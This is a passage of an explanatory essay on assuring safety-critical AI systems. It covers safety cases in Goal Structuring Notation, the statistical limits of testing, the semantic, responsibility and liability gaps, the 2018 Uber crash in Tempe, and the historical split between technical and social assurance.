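# Combining technical and social assurance for safety-critical systems that use AI

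## What assurance means and what its technical and social parts cover

Assurance is the work of giving people good reason to believe that a system has some property, such as safety, in the setting where they will use it. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Nuclear reactors, railways and aircraft are classic examples. Some newer ones use AI, such as driverless cars, tools that advise doctors on treatment, and robots that help care for frail people.

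Assuring these newer systems requires two kinds of evidence. Technical assurance uses evidence about the machine, such as tests, proofs, monitoring in use, and analysis of the model and its data. Social assurance uses evidence about the people who work with the system and those it affects.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a tool that advises intensive care doctors on how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One danger the paper describes is that the tool might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. What would a hospital need to know before using this tool to treat patients?

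### Claims, hazards and risk

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a named property and gives the conditions, period and uncertainty that apply to those limits. "The sepsis tool is safe" does not meet this definition, but "In its first year on the adult intensive care unit, the tool will wrongly recommend a vasopressor no more than once in 1,000 recommendations" comes much closer.

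The conditions in a claim describe the operating context, meaning the circumstances, places, users and tasks for which people design and assure the system. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) counts other software, hardware and the physical surroundings as part of this context, as well as doctors' ability to spot a biased diagnosis and the habit of relying on technology to make up for staff shortages. If the hospital moves the sepsis tool to a children's ward, or halves the number of doctors on the unit, the old claim no longer covers the tool's use.

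A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Habli's example is a car that misclassifies a "slow down" sign in fog. This may not cause harm, since the road may be empty or a driver may brake anyway. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, says the probability depends on three factors: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the sepsis tool, avoiding or limiting harm depends mostly on doctors and nurses.

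Residual risk is what remains after all protective measures. According to the guide, designers should first remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Some risk always remains, and ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than from all risk. They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

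Half of this engineering guide's definition lies outside engineering. Measurement can help estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, but it cannot determine how much of it people ought to accept. Habli also concludes that acceptability is a social notion, and that anyone who judges it has to ask "acceptable to whom?" and "given what else?"

### How assurance differs from testing, certification and trust

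Testing produces evidence, such as a count of the bad recommendations a tool makes on 50,000 old patient records. Assurance also needs an argument for why that count supports a claim about next year's patients. If the records came from another hospital with a different mix of patients, even a flawless test may support the claim only weakly.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a set of requirements. The certifier may study an assurance argument in detail before signing, but the certificate states only the result, and its value is limited by the quality of the requirements. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market, as one assurance technique among several, including risk assessment and bias audits.

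Trust is an attitude that people can hold for bad reasons. Doctors may trust a poor tool because its screen looks professional, or distrust a good one after a single odd recommendation. The UK guidance therefore aims for "justified trust", which requires both a system that deserves trust and people who trust it.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company, now maintains the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, rectangles contain claims (called goals), parallelograms describe the reasoning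 that links goals (strategies), and circles contain references to evidence (solutions). Arrows connect the shapes.

A small invented case for the sepsis tool might run like this in words:

- **Top goal.** The sepsis tool is acceptably safe to use on the adult intensive care unit of one named hospital.
- **Strategy.** Argue first over the tool's advice, then over the doctors' check on that advice.
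- **Sub-goal 1.** The tool wrongly recommends a vasopressor no more than once in 1,000 recommendations.
- **Sub-goal 2.** Doctors on the unit catch at least nine in ten of these errors before anyone gives the drug.
- **Evidence.** For sub-goal 1, the results of tests on past patient records. For sub-goal 2, the report of a simulation study with the unit's own staff, on day and night shifts.
- **Assumption.** Wrongly recommending a vasopressor is the tool's only credible hazard.

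The arrows from the top goal, through the strategy, to the sub-goals mean that if both sub-goals are true, the top goal is true. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to all of the argument beneath the point where it is attached. The assumption here is probably false, since a sepsis tool could also advise too little fluid, or advise the right drug too late. ISO/IEC/IEEE borrow a distinction from logic between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If the assumption is false, the case may still be valid, but it is not sound, however good the test results are.

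A second gap is easier to miss. The two sub-goals together imply that at most one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and slips past the doctors. Nothing in the case establishes that this rate is tolerable, although the claim of "acceptably safe" depends on it. Finding gaps like this is the main use of the notation. SCSC add that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The drawing lets a reader see the author's reasons and challenge them.

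Authors can also use strategies to separate different kinds of evidence within one assurance case. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance*, a method and software tool for building assurance cases, in this way to an AI-enabled digital twin (a computer replica) of UK airspace. One strand of the argument can contain claims about technical properties, and another can contain goals about the governance around the system.

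Safety cases are older than GSN and developed in response to disasters. In 1957, one of the plutonium-producing piles at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, although the Act did not at first cover the Windscale complex itself, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues date the first nuclear safety cases to 1965. The offshore oil industry followed only after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, which was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. According to HSE (1995), the British safety regulator, regulations of 1992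 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into force.

Each industry held that the regulator should set the goal and that the operator, who knows the plant best, should show how it meets that goal. Critics object that there is little robust evidence that the approach works. Its practitioners always meant it to cover more than hardware. Wilkinson (2002), then a manager in the offshore safety section of Australia's industry department, wrote in *Safety Cases* that a case is flawed if it covers technical matters at the expense of managerial ones, or the reverse. Wilkinson also held that the workforce must take part because workers know what happens in practice.

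### Technical evidence, and what learning from data changes

Verification means checking that the built system meets its specification. Engineers do this by testing, inspection, and sometimes formal verification (mathematical proof). Validation means checking that the specified system would meet real-world needs. A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification for the sepsis tool is to match the choices doctors made in the past. A tool might do this perfectly and still be no use if past doctors treated some patients badly or if next year's patients differ from last year's.

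A runtime monitor checks the system while it runs and warns or intervenes when a stated condition is not met. For the sepsis tool, it could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any vasopressor recommendation while the patient's blood pressure is above a set limit. Explainability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given output, for instance which of a patient's readings led the tool to recommend a drug.

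All of this is easier when people have specified the component. In conventional software, an engineer writes down what a part must do, someone else writes the code, and a third person can compare the two. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose the data and the training objective, but nobody writes the rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, and probably nobody could. Habli identifies two resulting difficulties.

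One is under-specificity, the gap between what people want from the AI and the concrete specifications that developers work from. This makes verification harder, because there is no complete specification to check against. Much of the assurance then has to come from the data. In Habli and colleagues' scheme, a safety argument for a model with one fixed purpose focuses on justifying the training and test datasets, together with the safety requirements and metrics that apply to the model.

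The other difficulty is opacity. Engineers cannot read a large neural network as they would read a program, so they struggle to predict how it will behave on untested inputs. Small, irrelevant details, such as stickers on a stop sign, can cause errors.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, are even harder to assure. Their developers build them without one final use in mind, so at that stage they have no operating context to assure them for. A hospital that later builds a sepsis tool on one has a context, but often lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to judge how likely harm is.

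### Ethical assurance and human-centred assurance

The sepsis tool, the doctors and nurses, the shift rota and the hospital's rules form a socio-technical system, whose behaviour arises from people, organisation and technology acting together. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, a complete system includes the personnel needed to operate it, and humans and procedures count as system elements alongside hardware and software. Social assurance covers the human side of such a system and has two parts that people often treat as one.

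Human-centred assurance means giving justified confidence that the people, tasks and organisation around a system work safely with it. Together with the tools in use, these make up the work system. Sub-goal 2 in the invented case, that doctors catch nine errors in ten, is a human-centred claim. Whether it is true depends on workload, training, screen layout and the culture of the unit. Habli and colleagues point out that staff who do not feel secure enough to disagree with an AI cannot really oversee it. If doctors catch only half of the errors, the share of recommendations that are wrong and get past them rises fivefold, from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, even though the model has not changed.

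Ethical assurance means giving justified confidence that using a system is ethically acceptable to the people it affects. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) extended the method behind safety cases to goals such as fairness, accountability, sustainability and explainability. They also insisted that affected people take part in the process, because an ethical assurance case would lack moral legitimacy without them. The missing step in the sepsis case is part of ethical assurance, because whether one in 10,000 is tolerable depends on who bears the risk, who benefits, and whether anyone asked them.

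A system can satisfy either the human-centred claim or the ethical one and fail the other. Suppose the unit is well staffed and its doctors catch nine errors in ten, but the tool learned mostly from the records of one ethnic group, and nearly all the remaining errors affect patients from other groups, whom nobody consulted. The human-centred claim holds, but the ethical one fails. Now suppose the developers correct the imbalance, and patients and their representatives hear about the risks and benefits and agree to the tool. If the hospital then runs it at night, when one junior doctor covers the whole unit and does not dare to overrule it, the ethical claim seems sound but the human-centred one fails.

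The second failure also affects the patients' consent. They agreed to a tool whose advice a doctor would check, but the tool they get at night is not the one they accepted. The hospital would learn this only from evidence about how its staff work.

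## Why technical evidence alone cannot show that a system is acceptable

An engineer might agree that the sepsis tool needs attentive doctors and fair data, and still think that more and better technical evidence would settle whether a hospital should use it. The case against this view has four premises:

1. Testing leaves some uncertainty about how often a system will fail.
2. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgement.
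3. Safety depends on what people and organisations do, as well as on the machine.
4. Technical and social claims depend on each other, so separate reviews miss hazards.

Each premise faces a serious objection, and the first and last need some qualification.

### Testing leaves uncertainty

If a driverless car has covered n miles without a fatal crash, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes is about 3/n per mile. This result, which statisticians call the rule of three, assumes that the chance p of a fatal crash is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of a clean record over n miles is then (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

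On American roads, a little more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash happened, the developer would need about 470 million miles in total.

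Aviation targets are even harder to demonstrate by testing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Testing with more cars gathers the evidence faster. A company with 3,000 cars that each drive 300 miles a day covers 300 million miles in about 11 months. But the calculation assumes that p stays constant, and a software update, a new city or a snowy winter can change it. The company would also be collecting its evidence by exposing the public to the risk it wants to measure.

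Engineers have never relied on testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no failure of verification has caused an accident in a modern aircraft, although the industry mostly uses elementary methods such as code review and testing. These methods work because engineers understand conventional software well enough to explain why it will behave the same way in the future. Large neural networks are too opaque for this, so engineers must use black-box methods, such as random testing, which give very low confidence.

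Even in aviation, strong verification has not prevented every accident. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, the step where engineers check that the safety requirements cover every hazard. In those accidents, the software met requirements that were wrong.

### Acceptability is a value judgement

How much technical evidence is enough depends on a value judgement about which risks are tolerable. The target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles came from the record of human drivers, but the choice to use it is not a statistical one. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people seem to tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from planes or trains. They also report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. If regulators adopted that standard, the developer would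 need 30 billion miles instead of 300 million.

Parliament or a regulator can set an acceptable level of risk once, and specialists can then show that each system meets it. Aviation works roughly like this, and where people accept the level set, a technical review can reasonably take it as given. Automated driving had no such agreement when *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) called for a wider discussion of acceptable residual risk after the first fatal crashes.

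A single number also does not show who bears the risk, and it gives no way to compare different kinds of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how a regulator should weigh mild distress among millions of chatbot users against pollution and injuries from one AI-controlled chemical plant. They treat this as a matter of values that people have to work out together.

Whoever approves a system also has to know what they are approving. Reducing a safety decision to a pass mark makes this easy to forget. *Understanding* (2026) generalises the principle from British nuclear regulation that decision makers should understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them.

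### Safety depends on people and organisations

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The immediate causes were faulty sensors and a badly designed automatic system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises the underlying factors that the US House of Representatives identified. Boeing was under financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. It made wrong assumptions about critical technology and pilot performance, and it had a culture of concealment, both internally and towards the authorities. It also had too much influence over its own oversight.

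Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. This engineering tradition studies accidents as products of technology, people and institutions together. Leveson argues that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as their defences weaken, often under financial or political pressure. A test result from before this drift therefore cannot show that the system is still acceptable.

Full automation could prevent many of the crashes that human drivers cause, but a driverless car still depends on people to choose where it may run, maintain its sensors and decide when to release an update. People also have to specify its behaviour more fully. Burton and colleagues point out that, without a backup driver, the specification must cover what the car should do in every situation, including those in which it cannot reach a completely safe state. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute,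 looks for the causes of risk in automated driving at three levels: technical and human factors, management and operations, and governance and regulation.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes the organisational side more important than it was for ordinary software. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares principles for assuring human organisations, software and AI. In this comparison, some of the principles for human organisations apply to AI more directly than they do by way of software assurance. The evidence is modest, because the only evaluation was a workshop in which practitioners judged whether the comparison looked right.

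### Technical and social claims depend on each other

A car might hand control to its driver when it cannot cope. One team could show that the car reliably detects its limits and hands over two seconds before a possible collision, while another shows that drivers take over safely if they have three seconds. Both findings could be correct, and the car would still be dangerous because drivers would have only two seconds to take over.

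The first team could write down how quickly it expects drivers to respond, and the second team could check that figure. Separate reviews can work well this way, but they fail when the teams don't notice an assumption they are making. This is more likely with autonomous systems because nobody can fully specify their intended behaviour.

### The semantic, responsibility and liability gaps

Burton and colleagues, a team that includes engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, describe three gaps that arise when people transfer decisions to an autonomous system.

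The **semantic gap**, which Habli calls under-specificity, is the difference between people's intentions and the written specification. It has three causes: the environment is too complex and changeable to describe fully, the system is too complex to predict, and the machine takes over decisions that used to require human interpretation and ethical judgement.

Traffic law forbids drivers to cross a solid line in the middle of a road, but people do cross it to get around an obstacle. A car that rigidly obeys the rule may hold up traffic or cause a rear-end collision, so it is unclear what the specification should require. Developers could train the car on examples instead of writing a rule, but then they would have to show that what it learned matches what they wanted. Burton and colleagues illustrate how hard this is with a network that assigns an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian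 in one video frame and 26% in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person.

The gap between what developers intend and what they can specify also affects medical tools. AI Clinician, a research system that advises on sepsis treatment, uses 48 variables to place each patient in one of 750 states, and ignores the patient's history. Its developers want it to help cure patients, but they can only specify a preference for actions that are likely to lead to states with better scores. A doctor at the bedside may see that a patient already has too much fluid in their body when the data in the electronic record still point to giving more.

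Better verification alone cannot show that a system is acceptable. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software that AI agents write, separates three things that need evidence: that the requirements capture the intention, that the model of the world is accurate, and that the program meets the requirements under that model. A mathematical proof can establish the third. The first needs accountable human judgement, and it is harder to buy more attention from the people with authority to decide what is intended than to buy more computing power.

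The **responsibility gap** is the difference between helping to cause an outcome and having the kind of control that makes someone morally accountable for it. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control for it to reflect their intentions and understood the action and its likely consequences. The semantic gap makes both conditions harder to meet. If designers could not express their intentions in the specification, the car's behaviour may not reflect those intentions. If they could not foresee how the car would behave, they did not understand the likely consequences of their design.

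This is the most contestable of the three gaps. Managers who release a system that nobody understands have still chosen to release it, and others can blame them for that choice. Burton and colleagues allow for this objection, since they say that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

The **liability gap** concerns compensation. Burton and colleagues explain it through English law as it stood in 2019. If a delivery driver negligently injures someone while working, the victim can claim against the driver's employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a machine replaces the driver, the victim loses this claim, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The victim would have to show that the company itself was negligent, or bring a claim against the manufacturer.

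The semantic gap makes both negligence and product liability claims harder. A negligence claim requires a foreseeable kind of harm, but an incomplete specification leads to harms that nobody expected. A manufacturer also has a defence if a defect arose after it supplied the product, which may happen if the system keeps learning. Parliament addressed the problem for automated vehicles in 2018 by making insurers liable, but that law does not cover sepsis tools. If a doctor reasonably relies on bad advice from such a tool, the doctor is not negligent, and the patient may receive nothing.

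To narrow the first two gaps, Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, ethicists, lawyers and people who know the setting work through borderline cases together, revising their judgements and principles until the two fit together. The philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. For the liability gap, they propose holding users of an autonomous system liable for it as employers are for their employees. They had not yet applied these proposals to a real project.

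### Where machine learning strains the principles of software assurance

The semantic gap also creates problems for principles that software engineers regard as settled. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly set out four principles, plus one about confidence, that they regard as the core of any software safety argument. All five are subject to the problems that Burton and colleagues and Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

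| Principle | Difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|
| Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. | Nobody can list every situation that may arise on a city street. |
| Preserve the intent of these requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones. | Training replaces many of the detailed requirements, so engineers cannot compare each step with the original intent. |
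| Show that the software satisfies its requirements. | Engineers rarely know how the component will work in every circumstance. |
| Identify and control hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. | Nearly identical inputs can lead to very different outputs, so a dangerous error may lie close to a test that the component passed. |
| Match the level of confidence to the software's contribution to risk. | The most dangerous uses need the most confidence, but black-box tests provide little. |

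*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues) concludes that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but engineers must supplement them. New engineering methods may well help with the last four rows. The first row is partly a social problem, because engineers must know how people actually behave in the street and decide which behaviour the car must allow for.

### The crash in Tempe

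On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with one operator in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find their probable causes and does not assign legal blame.

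| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | The radar detected the pedestrian. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | The car continued at about 45 mph. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | The predicted path alternated between standing still and travelling along the next lane. |
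| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | The predicted path was first stationary, then along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software planned to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around it was no longer possible. The software suppressed braking for one second. |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. |
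| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph. |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would slow only gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

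The fleet's experience on this route could not have shown that the cars met the benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles in total. By the rule of three, even no fatal crashes over that distance would be consistent with a rate as high as one per 190,000 miles, several hundred times worse than the benchmark.

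In a purely technical review, a competent reviewer with access to the design should have found the lost tracking history and the restrictions on emergency braking. The reviewer should also have noticed that Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The failure to allow for jaywalking would have been harder to find. A check against the specification could have passed, because the specification also omitted jaywalking. But Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them while the car was driving itself. A reviewer who talked to the operators could have learned that the specification was wrong.

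Investigators also found problems that no inspection of the software could have revealed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Uber had cameras inside its cars but rarely checked the recordings. In autumn 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

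The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that the pedestrian had crossed unsafely.

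One hazard came from the combination of the braking design and the operator's job. Uber could justify delaying the brakes because the operator was there to act, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when she could do almost nothing. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but she would have had to spot the danger without help from the car. Someone reviewing only the software could have accepted the operator as the backup without asking how attentive operators were in practice, and someone reviewing only operator training could have approved the instructions without knowing how little warning the car would give.

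A study of one crash, made with hindsight, cannot prove that a joint review would have prevented it. The crash is also a poor example of the responsibility gap, since several people at Uber seem to have had enough knowledge and control to act differently. But it does support the third and fourth premises.

### Could engineers simply guard the AI?

The Tempe investigation also provides good evidence for an opposing view. Volvo simulated how its own safety system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, conventional engineering might have saved the woman's life even with a distracted operator and a poor safety culture.

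*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes this kind of protection a general strategy. It recommends treating an AI component as an untrusted black box and surrounding it with guards, which are runtime monitors that can intervene. Engineers can often build a guard from conventional software that they understand well, and they then need much less confidence in the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

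This strategy suits a division of labour. Engineers would build and check the guarded system, human-factors specialists would study its users, and ethicists would examine its effects on the public, each using methods they know well. Separate teams provide independence, which safety-critical industries value because people often overlook their own mistakes. A large committee that discusses everything could be slow and superficial, and Burton and colleagues warn that their multidisciplinary method needs workable limits.

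Bloomfield and Rushby are right that a good guard can make a system much safer without anyone having to prove that a neural network is correct. But a guard needs a threshold for when to act. An emergency brake that reacts to every doubtful shadow will stop the car suddenly in front of other traffic, while a brake that reacts only to near-certain detections will let the car hit more people. Engineers can measure how many false alarms and missed pedestrians each setting produces, but choosing a setting also means deciding how much risk to place on passengers, other drivers and pedestrians, which is a value judgement.

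Guards for perception are a further problem because they may need AI themselves. It is difficult to check whether a camera has missed a pedestrian without another system that can recognise pedestrians.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of the case for social evidence. They describe the tolerability of risk as a social and political issue, and warn against drawing the boundary of a system so narrowly that it leaves out the people who use it. They disagree mainly with developers who try to achieve safety by making the model itself trustworthy.

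The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately. It considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Similarly, specialists could continue to examine an AI system separately without reaching separate verdicts on whether it is acceptable, provided that someone has the authority and knowledge to judge whether their findings support a claim about the whole system in use.

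Uber had no safety manager with sole responsibility for assessing the risks of road testing. Volvo and Uber had regarded their systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, their engineers solved both problems, and Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on when it resumed testing.

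## Why the two kinds of assurance developed apart

By the middle of the twentieth century, researchers were already studying machines together with the people who operated them. Technical and social assurance drifted apart later, without anyone planning it. The reason they separated affects what it would take to rejoin them. If the disciplines cannot agree on what counts as evidence, joint assurance needs new methods. Existing methods might be enough if the obstacle is mostly how companies, funders and committees divide up the work, but people would have to be reorganised, which is the harder job. The evidence leans towards the second explanation, although nobody seems to have tested either properly.

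### How they came apart

Safety engineering took shape around the Second World War and considered the people using the machines from the start. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues recount in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), military operators had realised that many losses and accidents came from avoidable flaws in both human factors and technology.

Researchers who studied work took a similar view. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London described what happened when British coal mines brought in new machinery. Small, self-organised teams had previously done the whole job of getting coal. Managers now split the job into single tasks spread over three shifts. The miners became isolated and stressed, and output was disappointing. Trist and Bamforth concluded that an employer has to design the machinery and the social organisation of work together,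 which became the founding idea of socio-technical research. But these researchers mostly cared about productivity and the quality of jobs, and they did not have to convince a regulator that a mine was safe.

The major accidents of the 1980s drew attention to how organisations affect safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets overruled engineers who advised against launching in the cold. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded that April, nuclear safety advisers began to write about "safety culture". Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha looked at the platform's management as well as its pipework.

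Software narrowed technical assurance further. Code does not wear out, so engineers could not estimate its failure rate as they would for a valve. They concentrated on whether the requirements were complete and whether the code met them. Aviation's 1992 software standard works this way, and so does the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which began to appear in 1998. This division of labour was sensible, and the record of aircraft software suggests that it worked, but it also allowed a software assurance team to do its whole job without meeting a pilot.

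AI assurance took its name and goals from this later period. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, traces both to software assurance and quality assurance. However, MITRE now lists 66 separate assurance needs under the broad heading of trustworthy AI.

Meanwhile, two new research communities had formed around AI, both largely outside safety engineering. AI ethics grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used by American courts to predict reoffending had wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's ideas to critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. The other community, AI safety, began with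 philosophical worries about machines that escape human control, and a 2016 paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these into a technical research agenda. Despite its name, AI safety is not a branch of safety engineering, and its researchers mostly study AI models rather than cars or reactors.

*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a preprint of July 2026, divides the recent part of this history into three overlapping eras. The first, from about 1980 to 2000, focused on assuring human organisations. Software assurance dominated from about 2000 to 2020, and AI assurance has been emerging since. The preprint combines the literature of all three eras into 20 precepts, or general rules for assurance. The precepts that apply to AI more directly than by way of software come from the organisational era.

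An example from outside the preprint suggests why the two kinds of assurance developed apart. A hospital cannot inspect a junior doctor's brain, so it limits what the doctor may do alone, watches their early cases, and gives them more freedom as they earn it. It could supervise a sepsis tool in much the same way, but it would learn little from reading the tool's code line by line.

If the finding holds, practitioners in the software era neglected assurance habits that AI now requires. The evidence is thin because the evaluation was a face-validity workshop, in which experienced practitioners judged whether the mapping looked plausible. They pointed out gaps in data governance, explainability, and teamwork between people and autonomous machines. Such a workshop can catch obvious mistakes, but it cannot show that someone using the 20 precepts would find hazards that other methods miss. The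 eras are also rough, since aviation had its software standard eight years before the stated start of the software era.

### Different objects, proofs and results

One explanation for the split is that the specialists study different things. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical autonomous machine as a set of sensors, decision logic, communications and actuators working in some environment. It includes people in the design as "predictable human interaction", one of several elements that keep the system safe. It discusses societal considerations in a separate chapter, after the technical research agenda.

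A human-factors specialist would instead start with the night shift and the tired nurse, and treat the AI as one tool among several. This difference is easy to overlook because both groups use the same words. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) discusses a project that built a neural network to predict how a driver would take over from an automated car. The project's researchers called their framework "human-centred" and involved users in evaluating it. Preston and colleagues did not think the label fitted, because they take a human-centred approach to cover the whole work system, not just one person's use of the AI.

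Standards of proof differ too, but the largest numerical gap is between two technical groups, not between technical and social assurance. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee, said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, while safety-critical systems call for an error rate of about one in a billion. Even a 3% error rate is 30 million times higher than that.

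Another problem for human-factors specialists is that their tests do not look like engineering tests. In *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people at Swedish automotive companies: five human-factors experts, four engineers, and one person who was both. One of the experts said that established tests are highly formalised, "but we are lacking that formality". A developer can run a formal software test automatically after every change to the code, whereas a study with real drivers is slow and expensive.

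The same interviews show how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a finished result. One expert cited a requirement that nothing the vehicle does should surprise other road users, and admitted that people in the industry were not yet very good at managing such requirements. The requirement is reasonable, but a programmer has no way of knowing when it has been met. Roytburg and Miller report a similar complaint about AI ethics, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the detail needed to change a model. Ethicists can fairly answer that some of their most useful results are objections that nobody can implement in code, such as that a hospital should not buy a certain tool at all.

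In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues came close to testing whether these differences make the tools of safety engineering useless to people who work on ethics. They interviewed 30 practitioners who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and introduced them to two established safety methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step can fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. System theoretic process analysis (STPA) maps who or what controls each part of a system, including people and organisations, to find unsafe control actions.

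Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give useful structure to work on ethical risk, and that the main difficulty would be fitting such methods into the fast-paced culture of the machine learning industry. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the disciplines are incompatible, because the practitioners gave first impressions of methods they had not yet used on a real product. FMEA users must score severity from 1 to 10, and they could argue for a long time about what score to give an insulting or unfair decision.

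### Departments, committees and funders

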